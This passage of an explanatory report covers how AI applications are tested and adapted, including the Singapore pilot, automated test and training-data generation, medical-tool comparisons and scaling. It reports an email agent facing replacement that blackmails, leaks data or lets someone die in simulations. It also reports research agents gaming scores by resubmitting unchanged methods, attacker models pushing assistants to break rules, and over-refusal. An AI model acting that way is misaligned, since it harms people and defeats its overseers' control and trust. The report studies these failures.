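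The text and the table also give different counts of graders. The text lists 14 applications with a model judge, 13 with human reviewers and ten with fixed rules, while the table lists 13, 14 and nine. On either count, most testers used both people and model judges. The foundation considers model judges necessary because people cannot grade enough cases, but it wants experts to check the model judges against human judgments and keep monitoring them.

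Testers could also check an application's intermediate steps as well as its final answer. The hospital's application extracts facts from a patient's reports and then recommends follow-up according to medical guidelines. Softserve, the hospital's testing firm, added one check on the extracted facts and another on whether the recommendation followed from them under the guideline's decision tree. If the final recommendation was wrong, the hospital could tell whether the application had misread the reports or misapplied the guideline. Both checks ran as ordinary code, so they didn't depend on a model judge.

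Many of the tests took the deployer and tester a combined 50 to 100 hours, spread over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds of hours. Much of that time went into deciding what to test, and most testers ran only a few hundred cases. Experts had to help choose the risks, annotate examples, check the graders and interpret the results, and the foundation thinks organisations underestimate how much work this is for the experts.

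The pilot is good evidence of how firms test applications, but it can't show how much the testing helped. The organisers chose not to see the results, so their report doesn't cover how many faults the testers found, how serious the faults were or whether the deployers fixed them. The participants had also volunteered, and the testing firms had a commercial reason to find the work worthwhile. A fair test would compare failures in use before and after testing, or between similar applications that were and weren't tested.

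Resaro, one of those firms, claims in *The What, Why and How of Generative AI Application Testing* that many real-world problems come from the way a deployer connects the model to prompts, retrieval, tools and interfaces. If that is right, many of them would remain even with a better model. The AI Verify Foundation has since followed the pilot with a standing programme. Under the terms in its *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), participants publish their methods and practical difficulties, but test results stay confidential to the deployer and the tester.

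## The case for letting models do the application-specific work

A third group of researchers agrees that each application needs its own rules and tests, but thinks models can write most of them. That would save much of the expert time that testing took in the Singapore pilot. If they are right, the airline could give a model its refund policy and get back training examples and a test suite. The airline's staff would write the policy, settle the cases it leaves open and check some of the results.

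These researchers mostly make their case by building systems, which work in similar ways. A model extracts individual rules from a document, invents ordinary and borderline requests that test those rules, drafts answers, and criticises or grades the drafts. The developer then trains a model on the results or keeps the requests as tests.

### Ten principles instead of thousands of labels

The method goes back at least to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). At the time, developers usually trained assistants on tens of thousands of human judgments about which of two answers was better. The Anthropic team wanted to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harmfulness, using about ten principles written in ordinary English.

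The researchers began with a model trained only to be helpful, and gave it prompts that crowdworkers had written to provoke harmful replies, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. They then told the model to point out what was harmful in its own reply and rewrite it. They repeated this several times, each time with a randomly chosen principle, and fine-tuned a model on the final versions. This model then wrote two answers to each prompt, and a model picked the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers trained a scoring model on these choices and used its scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human labels for harmfulness.

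People still supplied the principles, the provocative prompts, a few worked examples and all the judgments about helpfulness. Bai and colleagues admitted they had chosen the principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and thought future sets of principles should depend on where and how people would use the model.

They also hoped to save time by not having to collect new labels whenever the objective changed. For example, if the airline extended free cancellation from 24 hours to 48, it could edit one line of the policy and generate the examples again.

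### From a rulebook to training data

Ten broad principles are much simpler than a company's rulebook, which may be long, contain exceptions and change often. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Specalign*, tried to automate turning such a rulebook into training data. They took the rules from OpenAI's published specification for its models and had software label each one by, for example, its subject and whether it required or forbade something. Their system, SpecAlign, then drew sets of 8 to 13 rules. Each set stood in for one product's specification, with its rules ranked in case they conflicted.

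SpecAlign gives language models several roles. A planner picks a strategy, such as role-play, and an attacker writes a request meant to make a defender break a rule. The defender answers, and a judge decides whether the answer complies. If the defender breaks a rule within five rounds, its answer becomes the bad half of a training pair. The model being trained then answers the same request with the rules in its prompt, which gives the good half. Training on many such pairs makes the model more likely to give answers like the good ones.

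Wang and colleagues did this for ten specifications and three fairly small open models. Compliance improved in all 30 combinations of model and specification, by between 0.02 and 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average rose from 0.73 to 0.80 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.89 to 0.93 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.83 to 0.92 for GPT-oss-20B. The paper describes some larger percentages as absolute gains, but they are relative. In most tests, the models also became less likely to refuse harmless requests. At the reported price of about four cents per example, the largest training set, with 720 pairs, would have cost less than $30.

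Almost any deployer could afford that, but all ten specifications came from one AI company's general rulebook, so the experiment is weak evidence about something as specific as a fare rule. The method also depends on finding failures. When the researchers tried GPT-5.2 as the defender, it broke so few rules that it produced few usable pairs, so they chose a GLM model instead.

*SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) used a single model, Qwen 3.6-27B, for every role. The researchers, from Apple and Johns Hopkins University, supplied an eight-section specification and short lists of subject areas and possible threats. The model used these to produce 935 scenarios, and then 7,137 pairs of tasks. The tasks in a pair are nearly identical but differ in one fact that changes what the model should do, such as whether anyone has authorised an action.

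For each task, the model also wrote a rubric (a list of things a good answer must do), an answer that should pass and some that should fail. It then checked that the rubric sorted these answers correctly, and that the rubric and the good answer fitted the specification. To remove easy tasks, it attempted both tasks in each pair and kept the pair only if at least one attempt failed.

Finally, the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt and graded them. The researchers fine-tuned it on the answer with the best rubric score among those it judged fully compliant with the specification. In another version they used reinforcement learning, with the reward

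R = R_rubric × R_spec,

where R_rubric is the fraction of rubric items the answer satisfies and R_spec is the fraction of the specification's sections it complies with. An answer that satisfies the whole rubric but only six of the eight sections gets 0.75.

The model was trained on single questions and answers, but its behaviour also improved in simulations where it used tools over many steps. In one set of tests, an email agent that is about to be replaced can blackmail someone, leak information or let someone die. The base model misbehaved in 79.1% of runs, compared with 3.8% after fine-tuning and 9.0% after reinforcement learning. The self-checking seems to have helped, since the rate after reinforcement learning was 20.3% when Zhang and colleagues trained on the first drafts of the tasks instead.

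The content of the specification also mattered. When it included only the safety principles, the model's score on harmless tool-use tasks fell from 76.6 to 66.8, while the full specification left the score unchanged. Similarly, an airline that gave a model only its list of prohibitions might get an assistant that refuses refunds it should grant.

### Automated researchers and what people still supplied

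In SpecAlign and SIGMA, people designed the training procedure. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) had an agent fix safety failures by fine-tuning, with little human help, and Anthropic reported a larger experiment that August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) let agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 invent the training methods themselves. The methods targeted ten failures, including deception, hallucination and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

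Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about half an hour, and received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. Then it tried again. The agents could not simply train the small model on a stronger model's answers.

Chen and colleagues measured success by the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed:

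share closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

A rise from 0.6 to 0.9, for example, closes 75% of the gap. The combined score is the geometric mean across benchmarks, so a method scores zero if it fails to improve even one of them. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

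The agents also did better than 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The best agent method beat the best human one on all seven failures the researchers addressed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But in a separate comparison, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, which suggests that a lack of human ideas wasn't what limited the agents.

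In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

People still had to choose the ten failures, select and validate the benchmarks, keep one benchmark hidden and decide how much loss of general ability would disqualify a method before the agents could start. They also had to write and enforce the rules. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Using several benchmarks also mattered, because when agents optimised only one, the improvements did not carry over to other tests.

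The airline has no such benchmarks. Automated researchers would have nothing to optimise until somebody builds tests for its refund policy, and Chen and colleagues note the same difficulty with new or rare failures. The case for letting models do the work therefore depends heavily on whether they can also write the tests.

### Turning the refund policy into tests

*EDGEGEN* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the software company SAP that generates tests from an assistant's policy, tools and database. A model extracts rules from the policy and keeps the five most important. A request could break any combination of these rules, including none, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possibilities. The system drops those that make no sense and searches the database for records that fit the rest. A model then writes the customer's request and a list of statements that should be true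 of a correct response. Before accepting a case, the system checks it against the database, because a test about a non-existent booking would be useless.

Applied to the airline's cancellation rules, the same approach might produce these cases:

| Passenger's situation | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| Business ticket, nothing flown yet, plans changed | Cancel and refund |
| Uninsured economy ticket, booked 23 hours ago | Cancel and refund |
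| Uninsured economy ticket, booked 25 hours ago, plans changed | Refuse |
| Business ticket, outbound flight already taken | Hand over to a human |
| Uninsured economy ticket, booked last week; passenger claims the airline cancelled the flight, but the database shows that it didn't | Refuse |
| Insured economy ticket, booked last week, passenger's mother in hospital | The policy is silent |

The 23-hour and 25-hour cases are the kind of pair SIGMA generates. With the rules written down, a model can produce hundreds of variations on the first five rows, and the booking record determines the right answer to each.

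The model can also generate hundreds of variations on the hospital case, but if it had picked an answer without telling the airline, the airline would be training and testing its assistant on a rule it had never adopted. A better system would detect that two different answers fit the policy and ask someone at the airline to choose. Suppose the airline decides that the insurance covers the illness of a parent, partner or child. The model can then try cases involving a stepmother or a foster child, and the airline may find that its new rule needs clarifying.

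Models can infer some rules that an application's instructions leave out. Quan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTest*, give the example of Alice, who asks an airline assistant to add a bag to Bob's reservation. The assistant adds it and charges Bob's credit card. Neither the assistant's instructions nor its tool descriptions say that the person asking must own the reservation, but AgenTest inferred such rules from a model's general knowledge of business. It discards any inferred rule that depends on something the application doesn't record. This filter ensures that a tester could observe a violation, but not that the airline wants the rule. The ownership rule is a safe guess because practically every airline would want it, whereas airlines could reasonably disagree about the sick mother.

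AgenTest writes each rule in the form "given, when, then". For example, *given* that a reservation belongs to Bob, *when* Alice asks to change it, *then* the assistant must refuse. To test this rule, AgenTest puts Bob's reservation in the database and has a model play Alice. It generated 551 such rules for the airline, shop and phone-company assistants in τ²-bench. Assistants built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke 89 of them, and those built on Qwen-3.8-Flash broke 121. These were 3.4 and 2.5 times as many as the comparison methods combined found.

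The number of violations a test finds depends heavily on how the simulated customer behaves. When Quan and colleagues removed AgenTest's conversational strategies, the number of violations it found with DeepSeek fell from 89 to 6. A tester who sends one polite message per rule could easily conclude that the assistant follows its rules.

Other tools vary the customer more systematically. *SDialog* (2025), a software toolkit, can generate rude, neutral and very polite versions of a customer with the same problem, and a model fills in details such as age and urgency. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) prompts a model to write a whole scenario, including the customer's goal, facts hidden from the assistant, the expected tool calls and the criteria for success. In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), the simulated customer isn't given the policy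 or the correct outcome, so it can't steer the conversation towards the right answer. However, people wrote the correct outcomes and the facts that decide each case. The benchmark also selected personas that had affected results in a pilot, so its scores measure performance with customers who are especially likely to cause problems.

The generated cases can improve an assistant as well as test it. Abichandani and colleagues fine-tuned six open models on successful conversations from EDGEGEN's cases, and average progress on the airline tasks rose for all six. The smallest Qwen model rose from 0.26 to 0.37, and the largest gained 0.01. For models that a deployer cannot fine-tune, they used the cases to improve the scaffolding. GPT-5.4's average rose from 0.71 to 0.80 with the generated cases and to 0.83 with cases written by people. These results come from only ten test scenarios, so the small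 differences mean little, but results with the generated cases were at least in the same range as those with human-written ones.

### When one model writes, answers and marks

The main objection is that a model's mistakes may go unnoticed if the same model writes the cases, answers them and marks the answers. Suppose it takes "booked within the last 24 hours" to mean "booked yesterday or today". It will write a case that treats a 30-hour-old booking as refundable, then refund the booking and mark its answer correct. Generating more cases won't help, because they will contain the same error.

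A model judge can miss many more mistakes when it shares the assistant's misreadings. Suppose an assistant makes 100 mistakes and the judge normally misses 10% of mistakes. If its misses are unrelated to the causes of the mistakes, it misses about 10. But if 60 of the mistakes come from a misreading that the judge shares, it misses all 60 and about 4 of the other 40.

SIGMA provides evidence on both sides. One model did every job, yet it improved on benchmarks written by other people, so shared blind spots didn't cancel out the benefits of the training. But Zhang and colleagues warn that their method amplifies the model's own interpretation of the specification. In a pilot for one of their comparison methods, the model answered a sample of simpler prompts with the specification in view, then judged all its answers compliant. The answers may well have been good, but the model could have misread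 the specification in the same way when it wrote them and when it judged them.

The most worrying result is from EDGEGEN, where people checked ten airline runs that the automated system had marked as successful and found that only six were correct. On a benchmark of device-management tasks, four of ten were correct. The causes included wrong statements about what a correct response should contain, missing details in the task and errors by the model judge. With only ten runs, the true share for the airline could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 80%, but even 80% would be far too low for an airline that wanted to rely on the marks. The check also doesn't show how many of the errors came from a shared blind spot.

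EDGEGEN's data still seems to have been good enough to train on. A model can learn from examples even if some are wrong, but a wrong pass in a safety test may hide the failure the airline needed to catch. The argument for letting models produce training data is therefore stronger than the argument for letting them provide assurance.

Defenders of the approach can reply that different models should do the different jobs. For instance, Wang and colleagues built their evaluation sets with a separate pool of models to avoid depending on the ones that had generated the training data. This should remove the quirks of any single model. It helps less with mistakes that many models make, perhaps because they learned from similar text. How often model judges agree with experts is a separate question.

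People can also check a sample. The EDGEGEN check covered few runs and still exposed a serious problem. But random checks are poor at finding rare faults. If one case in 1,000 is wrong, a person who reads 100 cases has less than a one in ten chance of seeing a wrong one. The airline would do better to have someone read the extracted rules first, because a single misread rule can spoil every case built on it. That person could then focus on borderline cases and cases where models disagree. Human checkers can miss errors too. Chen and colleagues cite a warning that automated researchers could be dangerous on tasks where flawed human judgment lets their errors through.

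The most convincing reply is to use outcomes that ordinary software can verify. *CARE* (2026), a system for improving customer-service agents, sets the conditions of each test in advance and bases the verdict on what happened in a simulated business system. In *PersonaChatBench*, telling the customer "approved" does not count as an approval unless the assistant also calls the tool. For the airline, a database query can confirm that a refund went through.

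Even so, the airline can't determine from the query alone whether the refund was right, because that depends on the expected outcome that a person or model wrote into the test. Checking only the final state of the database can also miss mistakes. It would have missed the violation in about 60% of the runs where AgenTest detected one. For example, if the assistant reads Bob's itinerary to Alice, no records change, so the tester has to look at the messages and tool calls to find the mistake.

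## Whether general ability carries over to a particular job

A deployer who chooses a model by its benchmark scores assumes that ability in one setting carries over to another. Medicine is a good place to test that assumption, because physicians already use both general-purpose models and specialised tools, and researchers have compared the two on questions from real practice. In June 2026, two teams published such comparisons and reached opposite conclusions.

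Both teams tested OpenEvidence, which answers physicians' clinical questions with references to the medical literature. US physicians ask it more than a million questions a day. Like the airline's assistant, it is an application and not just a model. The company doesn't publish its architecture, base model or training methods, so outsiders can't tell which part is responsible if it does better or worse than a general model.

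### Two rankings of the same tool

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenEvidence, a specialised tool, did better than GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The study used 620 questions that physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence during one week. To judge the answers, 149 practising physicians made 1,156 comparisons. In each one, a physician in the relevant specialty saw two systems' answers to the same question side by side, without the systems' names, and said which was better or whether they were about equal on each of five criteria: accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness.

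The researchers summarised the results as a win difference:

win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons.

A system that wins 45 comparisons out of 100, loses 20 and ties 35 has a win difference of 25 points. The main results for two of the criteria were:

| System | Accuracy | Clinical utility |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 |
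| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

OpenEvidence also came first on the other three criteria, with its largest lead, 38.8 points, on source quality. However, ties were common. When physicians compared OpenEvidence with Claude, they found OpenEvidence more accurate 38.1% of the time and otherwise saw no difference or preferred Claude.

The study has several weaknesses, most of which Feng and colleagues acknowledge. The questions came from OpenEvidence's own platform, so they were the kind its users ask and the company has most reason to prepare for. OpenEvidence also ran the survey and paid the participants. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the evaluation, and they may differ from the rest. However, none of the researchers worked for the company, and they fixed the analysis in advance and carried it out without knowing which system was which. Physicians without an OpenEvidence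 account also preferred its answers, though by a smaller margin.

Another weakness is that the general models could search the web but were given little prompting and no detailed instructions for advising a specialist. The study therefore compares a finished product with models that had barely been adapted to the task. A hospital that built its own application on Claude might get better answers than these physicians saw.

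The results on sources also need care because the main analysis hid the citations, so physicians rated source quality from whatever sources the text itself mentioned. They typically spent about two minutes on a comparison, which left little time to look anything up. Every system also did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer of the two, and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. Length may therefore explain some of GPT-5.5's poor result, but it can't explain OpenEvidence's lead over Claude and Gemini, whose answers were about as long.

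The opposite result came from researchers at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin. Vishwanath and colleagues published it in *Nature Medicine* as *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (2026). They tested OpenEvidence and a second specialised product, UpToDate Expert AI, against three general models. Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, reports the scores on all three parts of the study:

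| System | MedQA (%) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

MedQA consists of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. OpenAI's HealthBench is a set of health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. The real queries were 100 questions that NYU's physicians had asked the hospital's own GPT service. Three physicians from a panel of twelve scored each answer without knowing which system wrote it. The AI summary that Google shows above its search results scored 3.27 on these queries, about the same as the two specialised products.

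*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction of the NYU team's paper. The company said that the team had asked for access to OpenEvidence to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, replied that the team had disclosed its relevant interests as the hospital and journal required.

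The more substantive objection was contamination, meaning that a model has seen a test's answers during training. The journal's peer reviewers raised it about MedQA and HealthBench, so the NYU team added the real queries. Two outside experts Spichak interviewed considered these queries the most convincing part of the study. UpToDate also objected to the queries, because the sample was small, other researchers couldn't reproduce it, and the graders had no rigorous clinical standard to mark against.

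Beaulieu-Jones and Nemati published a formal reply in the same journal, *Limited benchmarks constrain the conclusions of a general-purpose versus clinical AI comparison* (2026). According to *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), they question the conclusion because the benchmarks were limited in scope. That criticism seems right for the two public benchmarks, which are weak evidence of how well AI answers the questions physicians ask at work. A hundred queries from one hospital are also a narrow basis for a claim about clinical tools in general, though they may be a very good guide for that hospital.

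### How the ranking could flip

The two teams may have asked different kinds of question. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a Boston research centre and took no part in the NYU study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. If many physicians do the same, OpenEvidence's records will contain mostly lookups, while those of a hospital's GPT service will contain more of the hard cases.

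This alone could reverse a ranking. Suppose a specialised tool averages 3.6 points out of 4 on lookups and 3.0 on hard cases, while a general model averages 3.3 and 3.5. Their overall scores then depend on the mix:

| Mix of questions | Specialised tool | General model |
|---|---|---|
| 80% lookups, 20% hard cases | 3.48 | 3.34 |
| 30% lookups, 70% hard cases | 3.18 | 3.44 |

These numbers are invented, and nobody outside NYU can check the real mix because the team published only sample questions. But a different mix can't fully explain the disagreement, since both teams also used questions from HealthBench. The NYU team had a panel of three AI models grade the answers, and OpenEvidence placed far behind. Feng and colleagues had physicians judge the answers to 187 HealthBench questions, and OpenEvidence again came out ahead, with a win difference of 14.1 points on accuracy. The samples and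 some of the model versions differed, but the questions came from the same benchmark, so the graders and the scoring are at least as likely as the questions to explain the disagreement.

Specialists may notice different faults from other physicians. A cardiologist, for example, is more likely than a dermatologist to spot an outdated dose of a heart drug. Only Feng and colleagues are known to have matched graders to the subject. The NYU graders all came from one institution and may share its habits. But even specialists matched to the questions did not agree much. When two physicians in the larger study judged the same pair of answers, their chance-corrected agreement (weighted kappa) was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the criteria and only 0.09 on verifiability. Much of that disagreement averages out over more than a thousand comparisons, but a single verdict is still a poor guide to which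 answer was better.

The scoring method can also matter. The NYU graders marked each answer separately, while Feng and colleagues' physicians chose between two answers. Suppose a tool scores 4 on seven questions where its rival scores 3, then scores 1 on three questions where its rival scores 4. The tool wins seven of the ten comparisons, but it averages 3.1 and the rival averages 3.3. A hospital that cares most about avoiding terrible answers should prefer the rival.

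But that arithmetic probably didn't cause the conflict here. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports that the general models in the NYU study did better on most individual questions as well as on average. Feng and colleagues repeated their analysis counting only answers that a physician called "much better" and found the same pattern.

A likelier cause is the criteria the graders used. The NYU criteria included clarity along with correctness, completeness and safety. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that such a holistic rating favours general models because they are more fluent and conversational. Feng and colleagues asked about sources and ease of checking, which OpenEvidence advertises as its strengths. But both teams also asked about correctness, and their results differed on that too.

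Newer general models don't explain the reversal either. Feng and colleagues tested later versions of GPT and Claude than the NYU team did, which should have helped the general models, and both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenEvidence may have improved between the tests, but it has no public version numbers, so outsiders can't tell by how much.

Since counting studies can't show a hospital which of these products to choose, it could test them on a few hundred questions from its own staff, with patients' details removed, and have its own specialists compare the answers. The airline could do the same with last month's chats. Each would then be testing the products on the kind of questions it expects to face, and could decide for itself whether one dangerous answer outweighs ten slightly clumsy ones.

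### Knowing the guideline and using it

Scores on exam questions have little room left to improve. In September 2026, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reported that OpenEvidence's new model, Darwin, had scored 100% on MedQA, where the NYU team had found 89.6% for the company's product. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW–Madison School of Pharmacy, 2026), published the same day, described a study of OpenEvidence's answers about medications, in which the errors included a dangerously high dose and misread research. The pharmacists presumably tested an earlier version, so their study doesn't show that Darwin makes such mistakes, but a perfect exam score isn't good evidence that it avoids them.

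Zhao and colleagues measured how much performance drops between recalling a guideline and using it. They gave ten systems, including OpenEvidence, three kinds of task in Chinese:

- 319 multiple-choice questions asked what a named guideline recommends.
- 852 short cases stated the clinical question and supplied the facts needed to answer it.
- 365 laboratory reports from real patients came with limited background, and nobody told the system what problem to look for.

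One of the laboratory reports, for example, belonged to a patient with fatty liver disease. A good response had to identify the abnormal results, use them to calculate an index of liver scarring, compare the index with the threshold in the right guideline and recommend what to do next. Physicians broke each ideal response into points weighted by importance, and a model judge checked which points each response earned. Any serious safety error reduced the score for that case to zero.

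All ten systems knew the guidelines almost perfectly, scoring 0.975 to 0.997, but they scored only 0.292 to 0.658 on the short cases and 0.182 to 0.447 on the laboratory reports. On the reports, they averaged 0.770 for finding the relevant abnormalities, but only 0.165 for naming the guideline that applied and 0.160 for recommending the next steps.

The drop is partly due to the marking. A system could reach the right conclusion about a patient and still lose points for not naming a source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the prompt hadn't asked for one. The tasks also differed in format, and the researchers didn't test how physicians would score. So the results don't show that these systems give good advice in only a third of cases. But a hospital that had seen only the scores on the guideline questions would have had no reason to prefer any of the ten systems, even though the best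 scored more than twice as high as the worst on the laboratory reports.

OpenEvidence came seventh on the short cases and first on the laboratory reports. Baichuan-M4, the other medical system, came first on the short cases and second on the laboratory reports. These results give some support to specialised products, but the researchers tested only two, and they used OpenEvidence through its website but most of the other systems through programming interfaces. Across all ten systems, rankings on the two kinds of case were weakly correlated (0.19). With so few systems, the true correlation could be negative or strongly positive.

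### What specialised training adds

A specialised product's advantage may come from extra training on medical data, the documents it retrieves, or its instructions and layout. Search alone doesn't seem to explain OpenEvidence's lead in the Feng study, because the general models could search the web too. To find out what the extra training contributes, researchers need models whose origins they know.

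Two benchmark studies give seemingly contradictory results on whether medical models outperform general ones. In *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, medically fine-tuned models did better on most of the benchmarks than the general models they started from. On open-ended tasks, for instance, the medical model Baichuan M3 scored 0.57 and the general model Qwen3 scored 0.52. In *BRIDGE* (2025), which compared 95 models on text from clinical practice, medical models showed no overall advantage. MedGemma-27B, the medical model with the best average across specialties, ranked 14th.

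The two findings are compatible because the researchers asked different questions. The Medmarks comparison shows the effect of training a given model further on medicine. BRIDGE compares the medical models available at the time with the best general ones, which were often newer and much larger. A company could therefore improve its model by fine-tuning it and still get worse results than it would have from renting a general model.

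In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, the medical models other than MedGemma-27B did no better than several general-purpose ones. The researchers warn against concluding that medical fine-tuning doesn't work, because the models also differed in age, size and general ability. They also suggest that fine-tuning might do harm, for example by training a model on too narrow a set of texts or making it forget some of its general reasoning.

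Specialised training looks most useful when a deployer needs a small model. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma beat much larger general models on some tasks with medical images. The most expensive model in the comparison cost 500 times as much to run as the smallest MedGemma. On non-medical tests, MedGemma was only slightly worse than general models of the same size. For a clinic that has to run a model on its own computer, how well a small model performs may matter more than whether a huge model hosted elsewhere scores a few points higher.

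Training can also help when the right answer depends on an organisation's own conventions. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes an online hospital that sorts patients' requests into administrative categories. MacBERT, a small model trained on the hospital's records, outperformed a general model and a medical model, each with roughly 70 times as many weights. The medical model's extensive knowledge of drugs didn't cover which requests this hospital files as prescription refills.

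The researchers acknowledge that the comparison favored MacBERT, the only model that had seen the hospital's data. A fairer test would give a current general model the hospital's definitions and some sorted examples in its prompt. If that model did as well as MacBERT, the hospital would have needed only to supply its definitions and examples, not to train a model. The same applies to the airline's refund policy. Evidence that a model lacks local knowledge is a reason to provide it, but fine-tuning is only one way to do so.

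### When a patient asks the questions

All of these studies test answers to prepared questions, often written by a physician who knew which details mattered. Members of the public have to decide what to tell the model, and then what to do with its reply.

Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford tested how much difference this makes in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to user interactions* (2025). Doctors wrote ten scenarios, each describing a person with symptoms at home. The researchers gave these to 1,298 people in the UK, who had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose the right level of care, from self-care to an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, as a control, whatever source they would normally use, such as a search engine.

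The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models:

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group on either task. The models had the medical knowledge, since they could name a relevant condition almost every time when given the whole scenario. It didn't improve the results because participants often left out important symptoms in their conversations with the models, and didn't always include the right condition in their final answer when a model mentioned it.

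Neither medical exam scores nor conversations in which another model played the patient predicted how well people would do with a model's help. A deployer who relied on these usual substitutes for human testing would have missed the problem. This is also a concern for the automated tests described earlier, many of which rely on simulated customers. Simulated customers may be excellent for finding cases where a model breaks its rules, but they may also describe their problems much more clearly than a worried person does.

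The trial is limited as evidence about current products, because its three models date from 2024 and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were also acting out a scenario, and someone with real chest pain might describe it either more carefully or less carefully. But the trial is unusually good evidence on the main point, because the scenarios and models stayed the same and the only change was adding a person between them.

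A deployer could recover some of the loss through scaffolding. Vishwarupe and colleagues' clinical tool, which asks clarifying questions, addresses this problem. A passenger might ask the airline's assistant, "I can't fly tomorrow, can I get my money back?" without mentioning their insurance or their mother in hospital. A tester who types in all the relevant facts would see the assistant apply the policy correctly. The airline would have to watch some passengers use the assistant to learn what they experience.

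Even then, it would measure whether decisions improved, not patient outcomes. Ghassemi told Spichak that there isn't enough evidence that any of these clinical systems improves patients' health. Rodman thought that was the wrong standard for a reference work, because nobody expects one to affect patient outcomes by itself. His point seems fair for a physician looking up a dose, but much less so for a product that tells the public whether to call an ambulance.

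### Paid freelance work

A similar gap appears outside medicine. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI asked experienced professionals in 44 occupations to compare models' work with that of other professionals, on tasks such as writing a legal brief or preparing a spreadsheet. They judged GPT-5's work at least as good as the human's about 40% of the time. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. Human graders decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7% of the projects, and the best agent, Manus, on 2.5%.

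The projects were longer than OpenAI's tasks, and many involved video or three-dimensional design. Agents matched or beat the freelancer on only a few projects, mainly creative ones and especially audio and image work. Those agents are now a year old, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a client could get today. But the two tests gave very different impressions of the same model, even though both used real professional work and human graders. OpenAI's results would have been the better guide for a firm that wanted spreadsheets, but they would have misled one that wanted product animations.

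## Whether scale removes the failures that matter

Many of the failures described so far came from models that developers have since replaced, so a deployer who finds a failure in a pilot may wonder whether to fix it or wait for the next model. The better choice depends on what caused the failure and on whether the developer scales up the training data, the computing power used for training, or the computing power used for each answer.

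### Ignorance, weak reasoning and missing rules

If the airline's assistant doesn't know what a codeshare flight is (one airline sells the ticket and another flies the plane), more training data will probably fix that, because many web pages explain the term. More computing power in training lets a larger model learn more from the same data and usually improves its reasoning. More computation per answer helps when the model already has the facts. For example, if a passenger in Tokyo says they booked "yesterday evening" and the database uses London time, the model needs several steps to work out whether 24 hours have passed, and it is less likely to make a mistake if it has enough computation to work through them.

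The airline extended its cancellation window to 48 hours last Tuesday, and scale alone won't give the model that information. Thinking for longer helps only if the model can look the new rule up. Scale also can't settle what to do when the passenger and the airline want different things, as with the basic economy loophole that Claude Opus 4.5 found. A more capable model might detect such a conflict and request guidance, which would be very useful, but someone would still have to decide what to do.

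A model that lacks information can also appear to reason poorly. On ARC-AGI-3, extra reasoning effort helped GPT-6 Astra a great deal under the Standard harness, but hardly at all once the scaffolding preserved its earlier reasoning. A deployer with a similar problem could fix the scaffolding once instead of paying for more computation on every answer.

### Two models with the same score

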